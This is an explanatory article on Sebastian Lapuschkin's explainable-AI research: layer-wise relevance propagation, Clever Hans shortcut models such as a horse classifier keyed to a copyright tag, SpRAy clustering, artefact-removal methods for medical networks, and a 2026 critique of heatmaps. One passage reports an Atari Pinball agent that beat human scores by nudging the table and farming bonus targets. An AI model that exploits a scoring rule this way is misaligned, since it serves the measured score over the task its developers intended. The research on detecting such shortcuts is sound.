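# Sebastian Lapuschkin on explainable AI as a test of what models have learned

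## The problem and the first method: explaining single decisions (2015)

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research on methods that show which inputs or internal parts of a model produced its output. Sebastian Lapuschkin, a computer scientist in Berlin, and his co-authors use these methods to test what a model has learned. They argue that accuracy on test data cannot show whether a model solves its task or uses an accidental pattern in the data, so people should explain and check its decisions before they rely on it.

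Lapuschkin has published nearly all his statements of this view with co-authors. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues argue that validating a machine's behaviour requires more than measures such as test-set error. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a book chapter he co-wrote with Montavon, Binder and colleagues, argues that a model generalises well to new data only if meaningful patterns in the input support its decisions, and that nobody can make sure of this without an explanation.

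Lapuschkin studied computer science at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) from 2007 to 2013 and received his doctorate there, with distinction, in 2018, according to the biography in *Accessing the Hidden Space with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 guest lecture announcement from Universität Bremen. His thesis work won the Hugo Geiger Prize. He now works at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, which lists him as head of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group. He shares that title with Wojciech Samek, who also runs the institute's AI department.

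Lapuschkin published his early papers as Sebastian Bach. Fraunhofer HHI's publication list has "Bach S" on papers from 2014 to 2016 and "Lapuschkin S" from 2016 onwards. A search for "Lapuschkin" can therefore miss the paper on which most of his later work rests, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). He is its first author. The institute's retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, credits layer-wise relevance propagation to a team under Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin, both co-authors of the paper.

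### Clever Hans and the limits of a test score

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in a footnote. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine learning literature, adds that Hans read his questioners' subtle facial expressions, which came to light because he could not answer when he could not see a face. His answers gave no sign of this while the questioner was in view.

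A Clever Hans predictor is a model that similarly gives right answers by using a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the collected data but not in the task itself. Shortcut learning happens when a model comes to rely on such a link instead of the features that define the task. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Suppose a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and no others. The signature is an artefact, a feature that got into the data by accident, and a model can sort the pictures by it without using anything about the birds.

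A test set would not catch this. Developers usually gather one collection of labelled data, train the model on most of it and hold back the rest for testing. If they hold back 200 of 1,000 bird pictures at random, those 200 come from the same photographers, so the waterbirds among them carry signatures too. A model that detects only signatures will get all 200 right, so developers would have no reason, from the score alone, to prefer a model that has learned to recognise bills and feet.

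*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* states the point more formally. Nobody can sample directly from the true distribution of observations, P_gt. Developers get a distorted version, P, and both training and test data come from it. Test accuracy therefore estimates how well the model does under P. A bigger test set from the same source makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the model's accuracy under P_gt.

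Some spurious correlations exist in the world as well as in the sample. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so even a representative sample would link water to the label. Whether that link is spurious depends on what the developers want the model to do. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, they would want it to use the background rather than the bird's own features.

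The survey gives several reasons why models learn shortcuts when a proper solution is also available. Training reduces a model's errors on labelled examples, but a label such as "waterbird" does not specify which features the model should use. Training also tends to favour features that are easier to learn, and a signature in a corner may be easier to learn than the shape of a bill. When the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, the shortcut can even predict the label better in the available data.

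One could test the model on pictures from other photographers and places to see whether its score drops. Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that judging a model by its behaviour on independent test data is valid in theory. In practice, they object, covering the possible variations of an input takes an enormous amount of testing, and real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. Somebody must also already suspect the signatures to build a test set without them. Explanations of single decisions can raise that suspicion. In the group's best-known case, they drew attention to a copyright watermark on horse pictures.

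### How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation works

The 2015 paper produces such explanations with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP passes a model's output score backwards, layer by layer, until it has divided the whole score among the inputs. For an image, the result is a heatmap showing how much each pixel contributed to one prediction.

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass. The image enters the network as numbers, one or more per pixel. Each neuron j in the next layer multiplies the activations a_i of the neurons below it by learned weights w_ij, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer yields a score f(x) for a class such as "cat". LRP stores all the activations from this pass because it uses them when working backward from the score.

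The backward pass begins by setting the relevance of the output neuron equal to f(x). That relevance then goes to the neurons one layer down, each receiving a share in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. Neuron i contributed a_i w_ij to neuron j, so its share of neuron j's relevance is that product divided by the sum of all such products arriving at j. A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, and its total relevance is the sum of what comes back from each. Bach and colleagues arrive in this way at the basic rule:

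```
R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) · R_j
```

The same step repeats down to the pixels. Because every neuron hands on exactly what it received (leaving biases aside), the total stays the same in each layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output:

```
Σ_p R_p = f(x)
```

The authors call this a conservation law. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

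A simple example is a single neuron with two inputs and no bias. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the weights are 3 and 1, so the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The first input contributes 3 and the second contributes 2, and these contributions are their relevances. Multiplying each input by its weight is the usual way to interpret a linear model. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) present LRP as an extension of this interpretation to non-linear models.

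Adding a second neuron shows how relevance is shared in a network. It receives the same two inputs with weights −1 and 2, so its value is −1 + 4 = 3. The output adds the two neurons' values, which gives 5 + 3 = 8. When relevance is passed back from the output, the first neuron gets 5 and splits it into 3 and 2 as before, while the second gets 3 and splits it into −1 and 4. Input 1 raised the first neuron's value and lowered the second's, so its relevance is 3 − 1 = 2. Input 2 raised both, so its relevance is 2 + 4 = 6. Together the inputs' relevance again equals the output, 8.

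The paper discusses two defects in the basic rule. The first is that a bias takes a share of the relevance. With a bias of 1 in the first example, the output would be 6, but the inputs would still receive 3 and 2, so one unit would not be assigned to any pixel. The second defect is worse in practice. If a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero, so contributions of 3 and −2.9 turn a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. The paper proposes two fixes. One adds a small constant to the absolute value of the denominator, which keeps the shares smaller but loses some relevance. The other handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights that the user chooses.

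This freedom of choice affects how far one can trust a heatmap, since conservation alone does not determine one correct explanation. Bach and colleagues show this with a bad rule that conserves relevance but shares out the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 8 and −3, the output is 5, and the bad rule assigns them about 3.6 and 1.4. The sum is right, but the second input now looks like evidence for a class that it counted against. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints and leave the exact rule to the user. When they applied three versions to the same photographs and the same network, a small stabilising constant gave fine-grained heatmaps with a good deal of negative evidence, a large one gave coarser heatmaps with less of it, and the version that separates positive from negative contributions gave mostly positive heatmaps. They also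 left open whether sharing in proportion to contribution has an analytical justification. A later theory, deep Taylor decomposition, provides a partial one, since some of the rules follow from it as special cases.

### Why the gradient answers a different question

LRP was not the first attempt to explain single predictions, although Fraunhofer HHI's retrospective calls it the first general method for doing so systematically. The 2015 paper itself cites earlier work, including sensitivity maps, which colour each pixel by the gradient: how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. In the single-neuron example the gradient is just the pair of weights, 3 and 1. It stays the same whatever the inputs are, while the relevances move with them:

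| Inputs | Output | Relevances | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 13 | 3 and 10 | 3 and 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

In the second row, most of the output comes from input 2, yet the gradient for input 1 is still three times larger. In the third row, input 1 contributes nothing, but its gradient is still 3. The gradient correctly shows which input the score is most sensitive to, but not where the score came from. Lapuschkin and colleagues make this distinction when they write that LRP explains the output of the function "rather than its local variation".

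The third row also shows a weakness of the basic rule. An input of zero can never receive relevance, even when the fact that it is zero is informative. This is a problem for images, where black pixels often have the value zero. In one of the 2015 experiments with handwritten digits, the authors avoided this by rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so that blank paper could count as evidence too.

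### What the first heatmaps showed

Those digits gave the clearest results. The heatmaps for a "4" put strong positive relevance on the empty space at the top, where a "9" would have a closing stroke. When the researchers computed the evidence for a "9" in the same image, that gap had negative relevance. To check that such patterns reflected the network and didn't just look good, they inverted pixels one after another, black to white or the reverse. The score for the right digit fell fast when they began with the most relevant pixels, and slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Inverting the most relevant background pixels of a "3" turned it into an "8".

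This is decent evidence that relevance tracks what drives the score, at least for digits. Bach and colleagues admit that using digits mildly favours their method, because a network can learn the task well and people can see what matters in it. Photographs are harder to test because there is no neutral way to delete part of one. A grey box will hide a flower but not a grey road. The paper ends by saying it is unclear how to judge a heatmap other than by looking at it, and offers pixel-flipping as a starting point.

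On photographs, the heatmaps pointed to evidence in the background that nobody had asked about. To identify a tabby cat, a network trained on 1,000 object categories used the fur and also the road surface under the animal. An older type of classifier seemed to use blue sky as evidence for aeroplanes, which researchers had already suspected at workshops on the dataset.

The heatmap marks the road under the cat, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the road's colour, its texture or something else. The authors' explanation, that the road resembles cat fur in both colour and texture, is their own reading of the picture. In the abstract for his 2023 lecture at Universität Bremen, Lapuschkin acknowledges that most XAI methods give partial insight and "leave interpreting the model's reasoning to the user". He presents a later method from his group, Concept Relevance Propagation,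 as a step towards explanations that people can interpret more easily.

A heatmap also doesn't show whether the model should use the highlighted pixels. In 2015 the authors treated the sky as ordinary context and cited it to explain why relevance may fall outside the object. Relying on the sky is harmless for sorting holiday pictures, and may even help, but the same heatmap would be a warning sign in a system that has to find aircraft inside a hangar.

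## Finding models that are right for the wrong reasons (2016–2019)

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that relied on a copyright tag to recognise horses. Lapuschkin, listed as Bach, is the first author, and the conference version followed in 2016. The tag is a poor basis for the decision, because text in the corner of a photograph has nothing to do with whether it shows a horse. It is harder to judge whether a model may use the sky to recognise aeroplanes, because that depends on what the model is for.

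### The horse tag

The paper compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One is a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that compares many small patches of an image with a set of typical patches, averages the differences into a long list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to that list.

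The authors scored both by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a class above those that don't:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two models performed almost equally well on horses, but their LRP heatmaps looked very different. The network's heatmap placed the relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's placed most of it on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who expanded on the case in 2019, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

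They tested the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in it, but detected one after they pasted the tag into the corner.

The paper describes these edits through example pictures and gives no average effect, but it compares all the horse test pictures with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

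The Fisher vector classifier had a similar problem with boats, though no artefact was involved. It relied on the water, and treated parts of a boat that hid the water as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To measure how much a classifier relies on background, the 2015 preprint divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. A ratio of 0.5 means a background pixel gets half as much relevance as an object pixel. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratios, with those for boats and aeroplanes among the highest. The preprint concluded that test error was "a superficial predictor of model quality" for boats, and recommended using heatmaps when collecting data and choosing models.

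Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one of the models learned the tag. The Fisher vector classifier describes eight regions of each image separately, so it can give a corner its own weight, and the network had already learned from ImageNet what many animals look like. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing one factor at a time.

### Good and bad strategies in Atari games

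The 2019 paper also examines neural networks that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The authors saved a copy of the network after each of 200 rounds of training and showed every copy the same recorded frames. For each object on the screen they computed its relative relevance:

```
r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame)
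    × (area of frame / area of object)
```

An object gets a score of 5 if it covers 1% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance. Across six training runs, the ball became relevant first and the paddle soon after. After about 40 rounds, the networks started trying to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, and the tunnels' relevance rose until about round 80. A ball that gets above the wall this way hits many valuable bricks while the paddle does almost nothing. Human players use the same tactic, and the authors count it as real strategy.

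But if the agent lost a ball late in the game, it often failed to launch the next one and kept pressing "right" against the edge of the screen. Only the random moves built into its play got it going again. The authors suggest that the agent had seen too few nearly empty screens in training.

The Pinball agent scored above human level by nudging the table instead of using the flippers, the levers that keep the ball in play. It steered the ball through one target exactly four times to collect a bonus, then moved it to another target and scored there repeatedly, never nudging hard enough to trigger a tilt. The heatmaps showed relevance on the ball and the targets and almost none on the flippers.

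This is an excellent strategy by the game's scoring, as Lapuschkin and his co-authors acknowledge. It would probably fail on a physical table, where a few strong pushes trigger a tilt penalty, or after a software update that limited nudging. They argue that heatmaps reveal such habits after one game, while an observer without them would need to watch many. That seems likely for the ignored flippers, but they did not compare the two methods.

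### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

People still had to inspect these heatmaps one by one. To reduce that work, the 2019 paper introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of many images to reveal the distinct strategies a model uses.

It begins by computing an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, such as "horse", and shrinking each heatmap to the same small size. Lapuschkin and his colleagues used grids of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

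The next step links similar heatmaps in a graph. Two heatmaps i and j get a link, w_ij = 1, if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Otherwise w_ij = 0. The authors set k to the logarithm of the number of images. From the links, SpRAy builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

```
L = D − W
```

W holds the links, and D holds the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which L v = λ v has a solution v other than zero. They are useful here because of what L does to a list of values v, one per heatmap:

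```
(L v)_i = Σ_j w_ij (v_i − v_j)
```

If a group of heatmaps has no links to the rest, a vector v can assign 1 to all its members and 0 to every other heatmap. Linked heatmaps then have equal values, so every difference between them is zero and L v = 0. Each separate group therefore adds one eigenvalue of zero.

Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. Adding one link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second is no longer zero but is still well below the third. Real heatmaps seldom separate cleanly, so SpRAy looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the eigengap. (The experiments use a normalised version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.) A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person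 inspects the groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The authors describe four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the tag in upright pictures;
- detecting hurdles and other signs of a riding competition;
- detecting the tag in wide pictures.

Two of these clusters show the same shortcut in images of different shapes. A cluster is therefore a group of similar-looking heatmaps, and a person has to decide what it means. The paper says SpRAy produces its summary "without any human interaction", but elsewhere calls the method semi-automated, which is more accurate.

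SpRAy also revealed a pattern in the neural network that Lapuschkin and his colleagues had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. This added plain blue strips to the top and bottom of pictures of aeroplanes in the sky, and a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had high relevance on those strips.

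They checked this by padding the pictures in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score, and random noise lowered it most. On pictures of other things, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score, while noise, mirrored edges and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected if the network had linked them with sky.

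This result corrects the earlier paper, which had concluded that neural networks rely on the object and ignore its context. Aeroplanes were among the classes where this same network had the lowest average share of relevance outside the object. That average hid a small group of pictures in which the padding mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not think the network depended mainly on the padding, but they warn that it might report aeroplanes when a camera points at an empty sky.

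### The argument for checking before deployment

The paper's case for going beyond test error has roughly this form:

1. Models with similar test scores can use very different strategies, and some of those strategies rely on spurious correlations.
2. Those correlations may be absent where people use the model, and a model that relies on them will then probably fail.
3. Explanations of its decisions let people see which strategy a model uses.
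4. So people should examine how a model decides, as well as how often it is right, before they rely on it.

The experiments support the first premise well, at least for the models tested. They provide less evidence for the second. The edited pictures show what happens when a tag or a strip of padding changes, but the researchers did not follow any model into real use or measure its accuracy on photographs from another source. They show several successes for the third premise, but they can't say how many shortcuts their method missed, since nobody had a full list of those in the data.

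The paper also does not estimate how common Clever Hans predictors are. Müller gave his own guess in a 2019 Bernstein Network press release, *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he called it conceivable that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. The release does not quote Lapuschkin.

### Do heatmaps follow the model or the picture?

In *Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (2019), a commentary on the paper, Hernández-Orallo compared such tools with the way people infer others' intentions from their gaze. The comparison works only if heatmaps depend on what the model has learned. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues argue that heatmaps depend mostly on what stands out in the picture. Stefan Haufe, a co-author, had earlier cited the horse tag in *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) as an example of XAI used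 for quality control of both models and data.

Clark and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. Across three training conditions, they varied which pictures had a translucent watermark. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had it, so it helped predict the animal. In the balanced condition, half of each had it, so it was uninformative. In the third condition, no pictures had it.

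The networks in the confounded condition learned the shortcut. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. These networks scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermark and class as in training, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the balanced condition scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

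The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. Without a watermark the result was usually near 1. With one, the two versions of LRP gave these averages:

| Training condition | LRP-ε, cats | LRP-ε, dogs | LRP-αβ, cats | LRP-αβ, dogs |
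|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.97 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 1.94 |
| Balanced | 1.76 | 1.65 | 1.77 | 1.62 |
| No watermark | 2.32 | 2.17 | 3.18 | 2.87 |

The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Across the five methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the measure (R²). Whether a network came from the confounded or the balanced condition explained at most 3%. With all three conditions included, training condition explained 8% to 31%, largely because of the high values in the bottom row. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not depend on any model, also picked out the watermark.

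In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low values. The networks learned as well as before, but LRP-ε now gave the bright watermark less importance than it gave the same area in images without the watermark. This fits the known weakness of the basic LRP rule with inputs near zero.

They conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of XAI, including the Atari results, where bright objects stand out against a plain background. They do not rule out that learning matters too. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded condition than in the balanced one, and the difference was statistically significant.

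### What the 2019 experiments can answer

Lapuschkin and his co-authors do not appear to have published a response to the 2026 paper. Their 2019 study partly answers it, because the case against the Fisher vector classifier rests on edited images as well as heatmaps. The heatmap drew attention to the tag, and the edits showed that the tag changed the classifier's answer. The same is true of the aeroplane padding. Clark and colleagues also changed the pictures and measured performance to establish that their networks use the watermark, so the two groups agree on what counts as good evidence.

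The claim about the hurdles is more open to the objection. Both models found horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. Lapuschkin and his colleagues concluded from the heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the network used the horses, which the photographers had caught head-on in mid-jump. They report no test with the hurdles edited out.

Removing a watermark could change a model's output even if the model had learned no shortcut. The model may use the watermark only to subtract it from the image of the animal underneath, which statisticians call suppression. Adding the tag to the car picture is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than cutting the tag out, because the added tag pushed the answer towards the class it had accompanied in training.

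Edits also can't help with shortcuts that nobody thinks to test. If heatmaps favour whatever is bright or sharp, people will waste time on harmless watermarks and, more seriously, may overlook a faint shortcut. The 2019 study has no safeguard against that.

"Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn" contains evidence that heatmaps depend on the model as well as the picture. In the Breakout experiment, relevance moved to the tunnels as the network trained, even though the frames stayed the same. The tunnels are gaps left by cleared bricks, so they are empty background and hardly eye-catching. On the tagged horse picture, the neural network's heatmap stayed on the horse and rider, unlike that of the classifier that had learned the tag. That comparison is less clean because the two heatmaps used different LRP rules. The tag was also small, whereas the 2026 watermark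 covered about 12% of the picture, and Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, not the kind of classifier that had learned the tag.

Their measure is also limited because it uses the absolute value of every score, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Suppose two watermark pixels have relevances of 4 and 4 in one model, and 4 and −4 in another. The absolute total is 8 for both models, but the signed totals are 8 and 0. A model that had learned "watermark means dog" should give the watermark mostly positive relevance for "dog", but absolute scores cannot show whether it did.

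The choice between signed and unsigned scores also mattered in an earlier test, which scrambles a network's upper layers and checks whether its heatmaps change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which Lapuschkin co-authored, responded to that test. It cites a finding that Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the 2026 study, failed the test with unsigned scores and passed with signed ones.

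Signed scores might therefore separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones more clearly, but this is untested. Even if they did, a practical problem would remain. Clark and colleagues point out that people who see a watermark light up will probably assume it is important, and a bright patch of either sign could have that effect. Their code is public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with the signs left in.

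## Correcting models, medical AI and European rules (2019–2026)

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), on which Lapuschkin is the last author, proposes repairing a trained model that has learned a shortcut, rather than deleting the affected pictures and training again. Anders, Weber and colleagues argue that deleting the pictures also throws away any useful information they hold, and that retraining a large model can be very costly. A first preprint came out in 2019 and the journal version in 2022.

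They also had to find artefacts in ImageNet, which is far too large to inspect by hand. They extended SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, with a score for how cleanly a class's heatmaps separate into groups, and looked at high-scoring classes first. There they found a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles and bare upper bodies in pictures of swimming trunks. They also found occasional artefacts among the 20 lowest-scoring classes, so a class with a low score may still contain them.

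### Removing an artefact from a network

The repair methods, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), work on the network's internal activations. If the artefact is a coloured plaster next to a mole, for example, the researchers run pictures with and without plasters through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations there. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The researchers then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The vector v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, gives the direction in which a plaster shifts the activations.

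Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) suppresses the artefact at prediction time. It replaces the activations x with

```
h(x) = x − v (v·x) + v (v·z)
```

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of clean pictures. Every picture ends up with the same value along v, so the later layers can't tell from that direction whether there was a plaster. If x = (5, 2), z = (1, 3) and v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 2). The first number takes the clean value and the second stays as it was.

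That only works if v points the right way. Suppose the second number carries information about the mole, and the classifier finds the tilted direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The result is then about (2.9, 0.4), and most of the information about the mole has been removed along with the plaster. Later papers call this collateral damage.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) makes the network unlearn the artefact by fine-tuning it on training pictures of all classes with the artefact added, either in the image or as a shift along v. Plasters then appear with every diagnosis and no longer help to predict any of them. This takes longer than P-ClArC but gives the network a chance to learn other features. P-ClArC does not change the weights, so Anders and colleagues do not expect it to make a model generalise better. They recommend it for estimating more fairly how well a model performs without the artefact.

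Because the test pictures contain the artefact too, a successful repair may lower the ordinary test score. The researchers therefore "poison" the test set by adding the artefact to pictures of every class, and check whether accuracy stays high. In a trial with handwritten digits, they coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit. Some networks fell to about 10% accuracy when every test digit had that colour. After A-ClArC, all the networks did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the ordinary test set, where they scored about 99%.

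For skin lesions, they used ISIC 2019, a public collection in which colourful plasters appear only beside harmless moles. A network that takes a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. When they added the plaster direction at one middle layer, the network's average probability for the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30. P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96.

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured it on training pictures and used the same vector to add and remove the artefact, which partly guaranteed a good recovery. When discussing an earlier experiment, they acknowledge that such a test cannot show what the vector represents, and they used heatmaps to check. At the layer with the 0.96 result, some of the relevance in the heatmaps fell on the mole itself. At a later layer, it fell much more precisely on the plasters.

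They had more trouble with a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". The direction they computed for collars also responded to visible ears. In pictures of women, the correction often did not remove the collar's relevance, and overall accuracy fell. Collars and short hair tend to appear together in the data, so a method that learns the artefact from example pictures will have trouble separating them.

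### The Reveal to Revise cycle

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), with Lapuschkin again as last author, combines detection and repair in a four-step cycle. Its main case is the same skin-lesion collection, with plasters, rulers and the ink marks doctors draw on skin.

They begin by looking for suspicious behaviour, either with SpRAy or with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which shows the internal concepts a model used for a prediction and where they lie in the picture. The two methods can disagree. CRP revealed that a model estimating children's age from hand X-rays used the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand. The data set scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks bigger next to a small child's hand. SpRAy showed no corresponding cluster.

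The second step is to label the affected pictures and locate the artefact in them. The researchers compute the direction v as before, then run LRP backwards from it, starting with the product of each activation and the matching entry of v. This gives a heatmap of the ruler or plaster alone, which they turn into a mask so that nobody has to outline each artefact by hand.

They then correct the model. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an earlier technique, was the most consistent of the methods they compared. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the output is sensitive to pixels inside the mask. Finally, they re-test the model by pasting cut-out artefacts onto other test pictures and measuring accuracy and the share of relevance that falls on the artefact. If they find another fault, they repeat the cycle.

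One network went through three rounds, with these results:

| Corrected so far | Relevance on ink marks | Relevance on plasters | Relevance on rulers | Accuracy, original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 80.1% |
| Ink marks | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 80.0% |
| Ink marks, plasters | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 79.7% |
| All three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 79.9% |

The relevance assigned to plasters and rulers fell by about two thirds, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But accuracy on pictures with a pasted ruler rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%, and with a pasted plaster from 71.5% to 74.5%. Some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, since a pasted object can cover part of the lesion.

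Relevance and accuracy diverged more sharply in another of their experiments. They inserted the words "Clever Hans" into training pictures of one class, and one network's accuracy dropped to 30.2% when the words were on every test picture. A-ClArC raised it to 79.4%, yet the share of relevance on the words rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Judged by the heatmaps, the repair had failed, even though the network now classified most of these pictures correctly. Anders and colleagues had warned that a model can also be altered to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same, so a penalty on explanations does not guarantee a real correction, and accuracy on altered pictures is a safer measure than heatmaps.

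### Tests on medical data

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the cycle to four medical collections: skin lesions, pictures from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). Lapuschkin and Samek were the corresponding authors. The collections already contained artefacts, such as pacemakers, which are more common on X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. The researchers also inserted one artefact into a single class in each collection, so that they would know exactly which samples had it.

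Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), another method Lapuschkin co-developed, gave the best correction for ResNet50, a standard image network. It fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much the output changes when the activations move along v.

| Inserted artefact | Clean pictures, before | Clean pictures, after | Artefact on all pictures, before | Artefact on all pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
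| Black microscope rim (skin) | 87% | 86% | 28% | 76% |
| Timestamp (digestive tract) | 97% | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Extra brightness (chest X-ray) | 81% | 82% | 44% | 79% |

These large gains come from actual changes to the pictures, but the researchers had planted the artefacts themselves. For plasters, rulers and pacemakers, they report how well their methods find the affected pictures, not comparable accuracy figures from before and after correction.

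The ECG experiment shows that high overall accuracy can hide frequent false positives. The artefact was a second of static, added to one channel of recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. With static on every test recording, the network was still 94% accurate overall, but it wrongly reported a thickened muscle in 43% of the recordings from people without one. RR-ClArC cut this rate to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, while overall accuracy rose by only two points.

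Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were much harder to correct. RR-ClArC reduced their measured sensitivity along the artefact direction to zero for all three artefacts, but accuracy with the artefact present rose only from 27% to 31% for the microscope rim and from 25% to 31% for brightness, and stayed at 42% for the timestamp. The most likely explanation is that the networks still detected the artefact by some route that v did not capture. RRR did better, reaching 59% for the microscope rim and 54% for the timestamp, but it needs a mask and so cannot correct for brightness.

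In one older network, VGG16, P-ClArC also had the side effect of cutting accuracy on clean skin pictures from 85% to 42%. A "reactive" version, which intervenes only when a picture seems to contain the artefact, kept accuracy at 84%.

The software ranks pictures by how far they lie along v, a person checks those at the top, and the corrected labels give a better v for the next round. This turned up rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. Experts still have to decide whether an unusual cluster is a fault or a rare, valid sign of disease, and which concepts to remove. Pahde and colleagues also found that a very dominant artefact may not stand out as unusual, because so much of the class depends on it.

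Brain scans show why that judgement can be hard. In *Debugging, regularization and validation*, a talk from the Medical University of Graz, Tinauer (2024) described networks that separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, using 990 MRI scans from each group. The networks relied mainly on volume, and the texture of the brain tissue did not improve their performance. Brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so volume is a legitimate sign. But software usually removes the skull from the scan first, and the outline this leaves can also become a cue. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) attributes a shortcut to that step.

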